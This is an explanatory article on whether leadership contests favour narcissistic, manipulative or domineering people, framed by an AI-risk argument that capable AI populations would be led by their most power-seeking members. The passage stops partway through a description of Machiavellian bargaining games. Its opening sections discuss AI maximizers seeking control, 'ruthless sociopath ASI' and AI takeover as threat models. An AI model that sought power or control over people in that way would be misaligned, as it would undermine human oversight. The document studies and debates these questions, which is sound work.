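# Selection of Power-Seeking Personalities into Leadership

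## The claim, its terms and the argument about AI

Positions of power are scarce, and people compete for them. An old worry about that competition is that it rewards the wrong people: Plato wanted his ideal city to have rulers who were not eager to rule. The modern form of the worry is an empirical claim, that contests for leadership put people in charge who are more narcissistic, more manipulative or more domineering than the people they lead. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have looked for this pattern in student groups, companies and parliaments, and they disagree about how strong it is. The disposition at issue, a power-seeking personality, is a lasting wish for control over other people together with a readiness to work for it. (Someone who takes charge of an evacuation because nobody else will need not have one.)

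People also use the claim in arguments about artificial intelligence. One well-known argument that AI is dangerous treats a capable AI system as a maximizer, an agent that pursues one goal as far as it can and sacrifices everything else to it. Such an agent has a reason to seek control over almost anything, because almost anything might help it reach that goal. A common objection is that humans are capable too, and they seldom behave like this. A surgeon, for example, can plan a career fifteen years ahead and still go home for dinner. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects ruthless AI himself, has a fictional optimist raise this objection. The optimist points out that close to 100% of the minds anyone has ever met are not ruthless sociopaths.

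The reply is that the people who end up in control are not typical. Even in a moderate population, the least moderate members can come to lead, and if the danger lies in what the powerful do, the relevant character is theirs rather than the average citizen's. Tom Davidson reasons this way about would-be human dictators in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*.

### The reply in four steps

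Writers in this debate tend to assert one or two parts of the reply and leave the rest unsaid. Written out, it goes like this:

1. People differ in how much they want power over others.
2. Contests for leadership favor those who want it most.
3. Those who win behave like maximizers, or at least much more like maximizers than the people they lead.
4. Populations of AI systems will vary and compete in the same way, so their most power-seeking members will come to direct the rest.

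Each step needs mostly different evidence. Personality questionnaires support the first, and hardly anyone disputes it. Nearly all the research on leadership concerns the second. It includes experiments with small groups, studies that measure personality before anyone gets promoted, meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), outside ratings of executives and presidents, tests that politicians took themselves, and fieldwork inside corporations. Very little of this research bears on the third step, because a personality score shows how someone compares with other people, not whether that person would give up everything else for one goal. The fourth step needs theory about when selection operates, along with experiments on AI agents (AI models that people give tasks requiring many actions). Dan Hendrycks disagrees with Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich about whether AI development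 meets the conditions for selection.

The reply also blocks only the inference from "most people are moderate" to "capable AI will be harmless", and an AI pessimist can do without the reply. Byrnes, for example, answers his optimist differently. He argues that an AI that can found companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that succeed. It can copy what skilled humans do, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks that only search can go far beyond human knowledge, and that search produces ruthlessness unless engineers find a way to prevent it. His argument does not depend on who rises to the top of human institutions, so refuting the four steps would not refute it.

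### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the most prominent critic of the idea that intelligent machines would want to rule. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued in a social media post that fear of AI comes from confusing intelligence with dominance. The Decoder covered the post in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. LeCun wrote that evolution gave a drive to dominate to species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans, he argued, are intelligent but lack the drive because they are not social, and even among humans some have it and others "not so much". He concluded that engineers can build AI to resemble a brilliant employee who works for a less brilliant boss and does not want the boss's job.

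LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made the evolutionary part of the case in 2019, in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence is a means to goals and does not supply any. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. LeCun still holds this view. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), which discusses AI systems as research assistants, he says that even if the assistants outdo us, "we will still be their boss."

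LeCun grants much of the selection reply. Its first step is his own premise, and he comes close to the second, since his post says that the people who want to dominate set the agenda and adds only that they are not the smartest. He disputes the fourth step because designers decide which drives an AI has. The argument from evolution doesn't settle that disagreement. AI systems had no ancestors fighting over rank, but users and companies may still keep and copy the systems that are best at acquiring influence, which could bring back a drive that engineers left out. The staff member is also a design goal, and LeCun's post gave no method for achieving it.

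In May, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the two are different. If intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, he reasoned, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived, and nobody uses the word that way. The most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. "The physicists are not running the world," he wrote. In his account, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get very many people to work together. He concluded that training AI models to be good at coding and similar work is not an especially direct route to powerful AI, though he allowed that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

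*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) similarly reports that elected representatives seem only slightly smarter than average. If contests for the top don't select very hard for intelligence, they presumably select for something else, and the selection reply depends on what that is. One of Patel's readers proposed charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk, but insisted that intelligence is still a strong input, questioning whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Patel instead proposes trust, which would select against people who look too selfish, because a leader needs the willing cooperation of millions. But a leader can look unselfish without being so. A reader of Patel's essay on another forum doubted that the human pattern would carry over to AI at all. Physicists and politicians are usually different people, but an AI could combine a physicist's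 understanding with a politician's social sense, and run as thousands of cooperating copies.

### The traits and how researchers measure them

Few studies measure a power-seeking personality itself. Researchers instead measure related traits that each cover part of it, usually by asking people to rate how well short statements describe them.

| Trait | What it covers | A typical statement |
|---|---|---|
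| Narcissism | Grandiosity, entitlement and a need for admiration | "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" |
| Machiavellianism | A cynical view of others, with a readiness to deceive and use them | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" |
| Psychopathy | Callousness, boldness and poor impulse control | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" |
| Disagreeableness | The quarrelsome, cold and selfish end of the agreeableness scale | "Starts quarrels with others" |
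| Dominance | Gaining rank by intimidation and coercion | "I am willing to use aggressive tactics to get my way" |
| Prestige | Gaining rank because others value one's skill or help and defer freely | "Others seek my advice on a variety of matters" |

Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy make up the Dark Triad. Their statements in the table come from the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire by Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus. People in the general population have all three traits to varying degrees, and a high score on psychopathy is not a diagnosis. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the standard model of personality, whose other dimensions are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. The statements for dominance and prestige come from scales by Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and Joseph Henrich. The table includes prestige as a contrast because people can gain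 high rank through it without wanting to control anyone.

Some psychologists use "dominance" for what is really assertiveness, the habit of speaking up and taking charge, and an assertive person need not frighten anybody. A measure of a trait can also overlap with the outcome it should predict. For example, the narcissism scale in the Short Dark Triad includes the statement "People see me as a natural leader". Leaders have good reason to agree with it, so part of any link between that scale and leadership comes from the wording.

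Leader emergence means that other people come to see someone as a leader, or that the person gets a leading position. Leader effectiveness is how well the person then leads. The selection claim is about emergence, so it could be true whether power-seekers lead well or badly.

Researchers report most of their results as standard deviations or correlations. A standard deviation is the typical distance between an individual and the average. On a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in forty-four scores more than two above. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the correlation between narcissism and leadership is 0.2, people who score one standard deviation above average on narcissism score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average on leadership.

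### Selection, self-selection and the effect of office

If a survey finds that legislators are more narcissistic than the public, several explanations are possible. One is a selection effect, meaning that the difference existed before these people gained any power. Part of that effect may be self-selection, which comes from who chooses to compete, and the rest comes from how voters, parties or boards choose among the candidates. Another possible explanation is an effect of office, meaning that holding power changed them.

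In a hypothetical example, legislators might score 0.5 standard deviations above the public on narcissism. Before the election, the people who decided to run averaged 0.3 above the public, and those who went on to win averaged 0.4. Self-selection then accounts for 0.3 of the difference, the choice among candidates for 0.1, and the effect of office for the remaining 0.1. A researcher who tests only sitting legislators finds the total of 0.5 but can't divide it into these parts. To separate them, researchers have to measure people before they gain power and compare those who run with those who don't. An experimenter can isolate the effect of office by assigning power at random, so that narcissistic people are no more likely than others to receive it.

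The second step of the reply is only about selection. If holding office caused most of the gap, moderate people would change once they had power, and choosing leaders more carefully would help little. The distinction between self-selection and being chosen by others also matters for AI. A human candidate has usually decided to run, but an AI agent that an operator assigns to coordinate other agents has not put itself forward. A pattern that depends mostly on who volunteers would therefore have no obvious counterpart among such agents.

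### Wanting power and maximizing

Even a very strong selection effect would only show that leaders want power more than other people do. The third step of the reply is that they behave like maximizers, which is a much stronger claim. Grace strictly defines a utility maximizer as an agent that always does whatever maximizes a particular utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every outcome), given its beliefs about the world. No physical agent can do the computation this would take. She therefore calls humans "pseudo-agents, at best", meaning that they push toward goals without seizing every opportunity to advance them. She treats this as a spectrum, with thermostats at one end, and places humans far enough along it to be alarming. But she also points out that people pursue their goals all day and spend almost none of that time trying to take over the universe, because for nearly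 any human goal the attempt would take far more effort than the result could justify.

A leader can want a great deal of power and still sit in the middle of that spectrum. A vain president, for example, may want admiration most, but also comfort, good food, revenge on two or three old rivals and a career for his son. He may do a lot of harm, but he has many goals, and most of them can eventually be satisfied. He also depends on other people for admiration, which gives them a hold over him that they wouldn't have over a maximizer.

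In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes human moderation largely to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothesized brain signal that makes it pleasant to have, or merely imagine having, the approval of people one cares about. He thinks it explains why people follow norms with pride even when nobody is watching. He adds that sociopaths are in certain ways closer to the ruthless agent of AI theory, but he traces the pursuit of status and credit to the same signal that keeps most people decent. If he is right, the traits in the table differ in how strongly this signal operates. A narcissistic leader has plenty of the drive that stops people from maximizing, though in an unattractive form, while a leader high in psychopathy may have little of it. Evidence that contests select for psychopathy would then support the third step far better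 than evidence that they select for narcissism, and a single score for the whole Dark Triad would hide the difference.

Another defense of the third step does not depend on what leaders want. In 2009, a contributor to an internet forum on rationality remarked that people come closest to maximizing where a selection process is at work, as with money or the chance of getting elected, and that they are bad at maximizing happiness or the welfare of the world, where there is no such process. Politicians whose habits lose elections leave politics, so those who remain act as if they had been maximizing their chance of election all along, whatever their motives.

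This makes maximizing behavior more plausible among leaders, but only for whatever the contest rewards. The same contributor expected monopolists to be very good at keeping competitors out and rather poor at extracting the last bit of profit, which hardly affects their survival. By the same reasoning, an entrenched ruler would guard his position with great skill and be lazy about much else. Another participant warned that one can describe any behavior as maximizing something if one picks the quantity afterwards. To test the idea on leaders, a researcher would therefore have to name the quantity first, such as the probability of staying in office, and then look for cases in which leaders had to give up money, friends or favorite policies to protect it.

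## Theories of how contests for leadership favor or restrain power-seekers

The most famous argument for the second step of the reply, that contests for leadership favor those who want power most, is in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944). Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist working in Britain, argued that a system like the Nazi regime would bring thugs to the top whoever founded it. Many people at the time believed that the regime was monstrous because thugs happened to have set it up, and that decent people could run the same sort of system for good ends.

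### Hayek on regimes that need cruelty

Hayek considers a regime that puts one goal above all others and makes everyone serve it. Sooner or later the goal requires acts that ordinary morality forbids, such as shooting hostages or uprooting hundreds of thousands of people, and the regime needs people who will carry them out competently. People with scruples hesitate, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Officials reach the highest offices by serving in the secret police, the camps and the propaganda ministry, where humane feelings are a handicap.

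Hayek also thought that decent people have little reason to seek high office in such a state. The position is risky, leaves little private life, and offers no chance to act on ideals, because the supreme leader alone decides what the state is for. It satisfies only the taste for power as such and the pleasure of being obeyed. Borrowing a comparison from the American economist Frank Knight, Hayek wrote that someone who dislikes wielding power is about as likely to end up running such a state as a very tender-hearted person is to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

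Hayek explained the regime's mass following separately. He argued that a would-be dictator needs a large group that agrees on nearly everything, and that educated people disagree too much to form one, so the group has to come from those with the least developed standards. The dictator then adds the gullible, who will accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough, and unites everyone by naming an enemy, since people agree more easily on whom to hate than on what to build. This part of the chapter is weaker, because Hayek offered no evidence about education, and German physicians joined the Nazi Party at a much higher rate than the population as a whole. His argument about promotion does not depend on this account.

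The promotion argument depends on there being jobs that require cruelty, and a city council has few of those. Hayek applied it to totalitarian states and to societies moving toward them, and he stressed how far these were from liberal ones. He even granted that an English fascism might have a better type of leader if it came about without violence. People who quote his title as a law of all politics go well beyond what he argued. A weaker version of the argument might apply to a company that promotes the managers most willing to lay people off, but its effect would depend on how much of the job consists of layoffs.

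Hayek's regime also may not select for a power-seeking personality. The useful assistant he describes has no convictions and is unreservedly loyal to the leader. These traits are close to psychopathy or Machiavellianism, but someone can have them without much wish to command. Hayek brings in the wish to command in the other half of his argument, which is about who chooses to apply.

### How far a small advantage goes

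Hayek gave no numbers. A formula that animal breeders use to predict the results of selection supplies some. Suppose that a trait correlates r with success in a contest, and that only the most successful become leaders. The leaders then differ from the whole pool of candidates by about

difference in the trait = r × selection intensity,

where the selection intensity is how far above average the winners stand on success itself, in standard deviations. If one person in 1,000 becomes a leader, the intensity is about 3.4, so the leaders come out 3.4 times r above the pool on the trait.

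| Correlation of the trait with success | Average leader, in standard deviations above the pool | Leaders more than 2 standard deviations above the pool's average | Leaders below the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | about 5% | about 37% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | about 15% | about 15% |

Psychologists would call a correlation of 0.1 small. More than a third of leaders would still be below average on the trait, and an observer who met a few of them would probably not notice a difference. But the share of extreme scorers would double, because a small shift in a bell curve has the largest proportional effect at its extreme end. With a correlation of 0.3, a cabinet of twenty would contain three extreme scorers on average, whereas a cabinet chosen at random would usually contain one or none.

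Making the contest harder increases the effect less than one might expect. If only one person in a million gets to the top, the selection intensity rises from 3.4 to about 4.9, and a correlation of 0.1 then shifts the leaders' average by about half a standard deviation.

The calculation assumes that the trait and success both follow a bell curve and that the relation between them is a straight line, so that every additional bit of the trait helps equally. The second assumption is doubtful. Voters may like a little narcissism but dislike a lot of it. If so, the average leader could be more narcissistic than the public even though the most narcissistic people had a worse chance of becoming leaders than they would in a lottery. The formula also requires the correlation between the trait and reaching the very top, but researchers mostly measure correlations in student groups or among ordinary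 managers, and the figure may not be the same at higher levels.

Most careers involve several contests. Suppose a company promotes one in ten people in each of three rounds, which again leaves one in 1,000. If every round is decided on the same record, the result is the same as before. But if each round is a new test with new luck, a lasting trait helps every time, while luck doesn't carry over. A correlation of 0.3 in each round then puts the survivors an average of about 1.5 standard deviations above the original pool, with more than a quarter of them above two standard deviations. Zvi Mowshowitz's model of middle management relies on repeated rounds of this sort. If the final round instead penalized the trait as strongly as the first two rewarded it, the average difference would fall below 0.6 standard deviations.

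### Why contests reward risk

A contest can favor a type of person even if that type does no better on average. Suppose that ten equally able managers compete for one post, and that the one with the best results gets it. Nine of them have equally variable results. The tenth takes bigger gambles, so his results vary twice as much. He comes first about 24% of the time, compared with about 8.5% for each of the others. He comes last just as often as he comes first, but this is no worse for him than coming second, because only the winner gets the post.

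The gambler's advantage grows with the number of rivals. Among a hundred candidates, he wins about 11% of the time, eleven times his fair share. The advantage disappears when there are many winners. If five of the ten candidates get promoted, he has the same 50% chance as everyone else. If a firm dismisses only its worst performer each year, the gambler is more likely than his colleagues to be dismissed. So an organization with many rounds that each eliminate only a few people may remove its gamblers before they reach the contest that favors them.

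*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models this kind of promotion. Managers compete to succeed a retiring chief executive. Some are overconfident and underestimate the risk of their projects, so they unknowingly take bigger gambles and are more likely to produce the best result. The board wants to maximize the company's value, and it deliberately promotes overconfident managers even though they sometimes make investments that destroy value. It does so because cautious chief executives pass up good projects, and some overconfidence corrects for that caution. Too much does harm, and the board fires chief executives who are far too confident as well as those who are far too timid.

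Confidence can also win contests because people like to see it. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) describes simulated elections that Ronay and his colleagues based on the preferences of American voters, who favored candidates with a confident manner. In every run, the candidates displayed more and more confidence over successive elections. The more the weaker candidates used confidence to make up for their shortcomings, the less often the most competent candidate won. Ronay compares these weaker candidates to a type of male fig wasp whose jaws are 50% larger than its body size would suggest. The jaws scare off rivals, but the wasp does badly when it has to fight.

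Overconfident people overestimate their chances or abilities, but they don't necessarily want to control others. These models support the selection claim only to the extent that overconfidence and the desire for power occur together. They plausibly do in narcissism, since grandiose people overrate themselves almost by definition. A Machiavellian who judges the odds accurately would gain no advantage through Goel and Thakor's mechanism, though he could learn to fake the confident manner that Ronay's voters reward.

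### Who decides to compete

In all of these contests, the set of candidates is given. Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, studied the earlier decision to become a candidate. They argued that a democracy can get bad politicians even if every voter wants good ones and can identify them, because the good ones don't run.

Their model has able citizens and less able ones. Able people do better in office, but they also earn more outside it, so they give up more by going into politics. A citizen runs if

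P × (R − y) ≥ c,

where P is the chance of winning, R is everything that office is worth (salary, status and later earnings), y is income in private life and c is the cost of campaigning. Take an able person who earns $60,000 and a less able one who earns $20,000. Office is worth $70,000 and a campaign costs $20,000. For the able person, office is an improvement of only $10,000, which doesn't cover the campaign even if victory is certain. The less able person stands to gain $50,000, and runs even with a 50% chance. Voters then choose the best of a poor list. If office were worth $110,000, the able person would also run at even odds.

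Caselli and Morelli make a parallel argument about honesty, which their working paper *Bad Politicians* (2001) covers in more detail. Dishonest people can steal in office, so the same post is worth more to them. When the legitimate rewards are low, people who are both honest and able don't run, and voters may have to choose between honest candidates who are incompetent and competent ones who are dishonest.

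The problem can sustain itself because part of the reward of office is prestige. Joining a bad parliament brings little prestige, so good candidates stay away and the parliament stays bad. Two countries with identical citizens could therefore have politicians of persistently different quality. Bad politicians also have a motive to keep rewards low for their successors, because better pay would attract rivals who could beat them. If politicians could set their own rewards on taking office and did not have to consider another election, even bad ones would vote for high rewards, and good candidates would foresee this and run. Caselli and Morelli argue that rewards are slow to change. In American state legislatures from 1980 to 1998, nominal pay changed in only 41% of state-year observations, and 83% of the changes came in election years, at the end of a term. They also show that the problem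 can persist even when politicians can raise their own rewards immediately, if they hope to hold office again, because a raise could attract able rivals who would shut them out for good.

The model includes no one who loves power, but it can easily be extended to include such a person. If office is worth $70,000, as in the earlier case, and one able citizen has a taste for command that is worth another $40,000 to him, then office is worth $110,000 to him. He runs, while equally able people without that taste do not. Voters who care only about competence will elect him. They will have put a power-seeker in charge without favoring power-seeking, so a study of how voters choose between candidates would not reveal any preference for power-seekers.

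Caselli and Morelli conclude that higher rewards bring in better people, assuming that everyone values those rewards about equally. Ronay, by contrast, suspects that very high corporate pay attracts people who care little for those they oversee, and that leaders who rely on respect often lack the motivation to compete with them. In 2021 the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index were paid an average of $18.3 million, 324 times the median worker's pay. Both views can be right if they apply to different amounts and kinds of reward. A decent salary removes a reason for able people to stay away, whereas adding power to a post makes it more attractive mainly to those who want power.

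### Prestige as another way up

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White described how people can also be given leadership without taking it or competing for it. Humans learn a great deal by copying, and they argued that natural selection favored learners who could pick out the most successful people and imitate them. To copy a good hunter well, learners have to spend time near him, so they offered him praise, favors and deference in return for access. He gains high rank without threatening anyone, but he can lose it if his followers have nothing more to learn from him and go elsewhere.

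If prestige decides who leads, contests should favor the skilled and generous. Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, reviews evidence that people who rise by prestige tend to be kind, humble and helpful, while those who rise by dominance tend to be aggressive and self-interested. Influence gained through dominance also seems to fade. In a study of student project teams that Cheng describes, domineering members had a lot of influence over decisions at first, but their advantage had fallen sharply or vanished by the fourth week, although their teammates still saw them as domineering. The influence of prestigious members grew over the four months. These teams were fairly equal and had no formal boss, so a domineering manager who can fire people may not lose influence so quickly.

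The link between prestige and skill is central to the theory, but weak. A 2019 paper, *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, found both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but neither was related to how much people knew about the task. If prestige goes to people who merely seem knowledgeable, people can gain it by bluffing, as in Ronay's elections.

Prestige also describes how someone gets rank more than why they want it. An ambitious person in a group that rewards generosity has good reason to be generous. Ronay notes that most modern leaders mix dominance and prestige, since a bully needs allies and a respected leader sometimes needs to threaten a shirker. A power-seeker who rises by being useful does less damage on the way up, but the group still ends up with a power-seeker in charge, and may not find out until he no longer needs its good opinion.

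### Followers who combine against bullies

Nomadic hunter-gatherers live in small bands with very little hierarchy. Many anthropologists attribute this to circumstances, such as the fact that people who constantly move camp can't accumulate wealth. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Christopher Boehm (1999), an anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, argued that hunter-gatherers keep themselves equal on purpose. He thought that people readily try to dominate one another and that every band has a potential bully, but that bullies are stopped because "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong."

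Egalitarian societies use increasingly severe methods to restrain power-seekers. People keep track of one another's conduct through gossip. If a man among the !Kung of the Kalahari acts superior, others may call him "Big Chief" to humble him. When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get people to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny. If a leader gives orders, people may ignore him or move to another band. The last resort is killing. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) collects reports of such killings from several continents. For example, !Kung communities sometimes executed "extremely aggressive men", and a Yaruro "chief" in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders.

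Ronay cites Boehm's work on 48 small-scale societies, in which 80% of the recorded cases of collective opposition aimed to unseat someone who had become too dominant. The figure doesn't measure how often bullies faced opposition, because an ethnographer is much more likely to record an execution than a year in which everyone tolerated an overbearing headman.

It is unclear whether leveling selects different people as leaders or only restrains the same people. Boehm warns against concluding that bands choose naturally unassertive leaders, even though the !Kung disqualify arrogant or boastful people from leading. A band has perhaps half a dozen adult hunters to choose from, and anyone with political sense knows how to behave. The Arapaho expected their chiefs to be strong with whites and humble at home, and the chiefs hated the humble role. The Kutchin of northern North America wanted a leader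 who was generous but also driven and a little ruthless. Leveling of this kind restrains power-seekers only while others are watching them.

Ronay and his colleagues tested the basic mechanism in experiments. In one, 352 master's students role-played company boards of seven. Half of the boards had a leader who had scored especially high on dominance, and the rest had one who had scored low on dominance and high on prestige. The leaders had to win support for a merger and fend off term limits on their own position. Dominant leaders provoked more opposition and won fewer votes. Because the other leaders were also more prestigious, the result may reflect respect for them as much as dislike of dominance. In two online experiments with 894 working adults, the researchers varied how domineering a leader's written introduction sounded. Participants could vote to replace the leader, but if the vote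 wasn't unanimous, the leader could take away their bonus. Many still voted against domineering leaders, even when they could have left for another group without penalty.

To combine against the strongest, weaker people need conditions that hunter-gatherers have and citizens of large states often lack. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* presents a mathematical model in which individuals of very different strength fight over resources and sometimes help each other. When their help succeeds, they become more willing to help again. Once they meet often enough and remember favors for long enough, alliances against the strongest form quite suddenly. In a group somewhat below that threshold, the strongest get most of the resources and the rest are not even partly protected.

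Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, let some people store wealth, leave it to their children and use it to pay soldiers. Modern rulers can also directly interfere with people's efforts to act together. Ronay describes a study of millions of Chinese social media posts, which found that censors tolerated criticism of the state but removed posts that could set off collective action. Followers may want a domineering leader when they feel threatened by another group or by economic trouble, which gives such a leader a reason to keep them feeling threatened.

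### What evidence could refute these theories

Hayek's argument implies that selection for ruthlessness is stronger for posts that require more coercion. The personnel files of a fallen dictatorship could test this if they contain assessments from before recruitment. If Hayek is right, those assessments should show that future secret policemen were more callous than future officials of the agriculture ministry. If the two groups were alike when they joined and differed only later, the work changed them and selection had little effect. Tests of politicians in peaceful democracies can't refute Hayek, since he never claimed that democracies select for cruelty.

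In Caselli and Morelli's model, candidates are already worse than similar citizens who never ran, and voters reduce the difference. Evidence that candidates resemble other citizens but winners are worse would contradict the model. The model could also be tested if a country raised mayors' salaries in only some towns. Caselli and Morelli would expect abler and more honest candidates in those towns. Higher pay might also attract more power-seekers if they care more than others about the rewards of office, so researchers would have to measure ability and the desire for power separately.

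*Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, a paper that builds on Goel and Thakor's model, reports that disproportionately many overconfident chief executives work and retire in innovative industries. This fits a promotion contest in which big gambles win, but overconfident people may simply prefer such industries. A better test of the model would compare chief executives with the managers they beat in the same company. If the winners are no more overconfident than the runners-up, the promotion contest can't be the cause.

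Researchers can use the formula to check whether findings are consistent. If narcissism correlates 0.1 with success, a single contest for the top 1 in 1,000 can't select leaders who are a full standard deviation more narcissistic than the public, and even three separate rounds would produce a gap of only about half a standard deviation. A researcher who found both the weak correlation and the large gap would have to look for another cause, such as self-selection or an effect of holding office, or suspect one of the measurements.

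Accounts that base all status on conflict directly rival prestige theory. As *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes them, the threat or use of harm is both necessary and sufficient for status, and being valuable to others is neither. A person whom many obey and nobody fears would refute that view. The prestige account would fail if people kept deferring to leaders who had nothing to offer and no means of hurting anyone. If Boehm's theory is right, domineering leaders should be rare, or at least subdued, where followers can easily talk in private, leave and remove whoever is in charge. It would be hard to maintain that followers restrain bullies if volunteer clubs, which members can quit at any time, had as many bullies in charge as armies do.

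## Experiments on who takes the lead and whom groups choose

Psychologists can observe a contest for leadership from the start by giving strangers a task and no leader. In a leaderless group discussion, participants first fill in a personality questionnaire. Groups of four or five then have to agree on something, such as which of several applicants should get a job. Afterwards, participants rate how much each of the others led the discussion, or trained observers do so. The personality scores come first and nobody starts out with a position, so the effects of holding a leadership position can't explain the results. Companies use similar discussions to assess managers, so doing well in one can help a person's career.

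### Narcissism in groups of four

*Leader Emergence* (Brunell, Gentry and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies of narcissism and leadership in groups. In the first, 432 psychology students formed committees of four to choose the director of a student union. Each student argued for a different candidate, and a pilot group had judged the candidates equally qualified. The correlation between a student's narcissism and the leadership ratings from the other three was 0.16. In the second study, 408 students imagined that they had been shipwrecked and ranked 15 salvaged items by their importance for survival. The correlation was 0.08. In the third, 153 working managers with an average age of 44 played a school board deciding how to spend a large donation. Two trained observers rated who led, and the correlation between narcissism and their ratings was 0.20.

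These effects are small. By chance alone, the most narcissistic member of a group of four would get the highest leadership rating 25% of the time. If both narcissism and the ratings follow a bell curve, the correlations in the three studies raise this to between 28% and 33%, so in most groups someone else gets the highest rating.

Brunell and colleagues separated two of the traits measured by the students' questionnaire, power ("I have a strong will to power") and exhibitionism ("I like to be the center of attention"). When they controlled for sex, self-esteem and the Big Five, power still predicted how the other students rated someone, but exhibitionism did not and overall narcissism no longer did. The managers' results pointed the same way, though the two scales were unreliable in that sample.

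This is fairly direct support for the claim that contests favor people who want power, since a strong will to power is close to the definition of a power-seeking personality. But as with the Short Dark Triad, part of the link may come from the wording, since the power scale includes the statement "I have a natural talent for influencing people". (The researchers had removed three items about leadership from the total narcissism score, but this one remained.)

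Another result from Brunell and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim. After each discussion, the researchers asked the students how much they had wanted to lead. In the student-union task, the answers correlated 0.44 with the ratings from the rest of the group, much more than narcissism did. That figure may be too high, because people who have just led a discussion may decide that they wanted to. In the shipwreck task the correlation was 0.08, which suggests that wanting to lead sometimes makes almost no difference. The correlations may differ because people who like to prevail have an advantage when everyone has to argue for a candidate, while a list of salvaged items gives them less to argue about.

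Narcissistic students did not earn their position by doing the task better. They were no more likely than other students to get their candidate chosen, and their survival rankings were no closer to an expert's.

### Why groups may not notice a bad leader

A group could in principle correct for this by judging leaders on results. In an experiment published in 2011, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam tested whether groups do. They had 50 groups of three students choose a secret agent from three candidates. Each student received only nine of the 15 facts about each candidate. In each student's set, candidate B looked best, with six good points and two bad ones, while candidate A had three of each. In the full set, A was best, with nine good points and three bad ones, while B had six of each. A group could therefore recognize the best candidate only if its members shared what they knew.

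A computer picked each group's leader at random, so the experiment doesn't show that groups choose narcissists. The more narcissistic the leader was, the more authority the other two members saw in him or her (a correlation of 0.54) and the more effective they thought the leader was (0.39). Yet groups with narcissistic leaders shared less of the information that only one member had, and they chose the right candidate less often. Members rated the exchange of information as worse under narcissistic leaders, but this apparently didn't lower their opinion of the leader.

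These students never learned whether they had picked the right candidate. A board that sees quarterly results has more evidence about its choice, but it seldom learns what would have happened under a different leader.

### Fear and respect among strangers

Questionnaires about narcissism miss people who get their way by intimidation but have no special need for admiration. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) compared dominance with prestige as ways of gaining influence. The study placed 191 students in 36 single-sex groups. Each student first privately ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and each member earned $5 if it scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her", and on how influential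 each person had been.

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as the group saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence on the joint ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much the group liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |

The figures are correlations. Groups saw both domineering and respected members as influential, and these were mostly different people, since dominance and prestige were unrelated to each other. Outside observers who watched the videos largely agreed. In a second study, Cheng and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching clips of the discussions. These viewers looked longer at both types than at other group members.

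The effect on the decision itself was much weaker, so domineering students seem to have impressed people more than they influenced the outcome. Cheng and colleagues measured this effect by how close the joint ranking came to each student's private one. This measure can overstate influence, because a silent student whose private ranking happened to match everyone else's would still score highly.

It is also doubtful that the students felt much fear. The average dominance rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and no student had any means of punishing another. What the groups called dominance may have been closer to assertiveness. They also rated it after the discussion, so taking over may have made a student seem domineering, rather than the other way around. The experiment is good evidence that strangers will follow someone they don't particularly like, but weaker evidence that a lasting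 wish to control others helps a person get ahead. Brunell's questionnaires are better evidence for the latter because the students completed them before they met.

### Machiavellians at the bargaining table

Laboratory research on Machiavellianism started with bargaining games. The American social psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis turned ideas from Machiavelli's writings into a questionnaire, then had people with different scores play against each other. They published the results in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). In the simplest game, three players sat in front of ten one-dollar bills. Any two could take all the money if they agreed on how to divide it, and the third got nothing. Each of the seven groups had one high scorer, one middling scorer and one low scorer.

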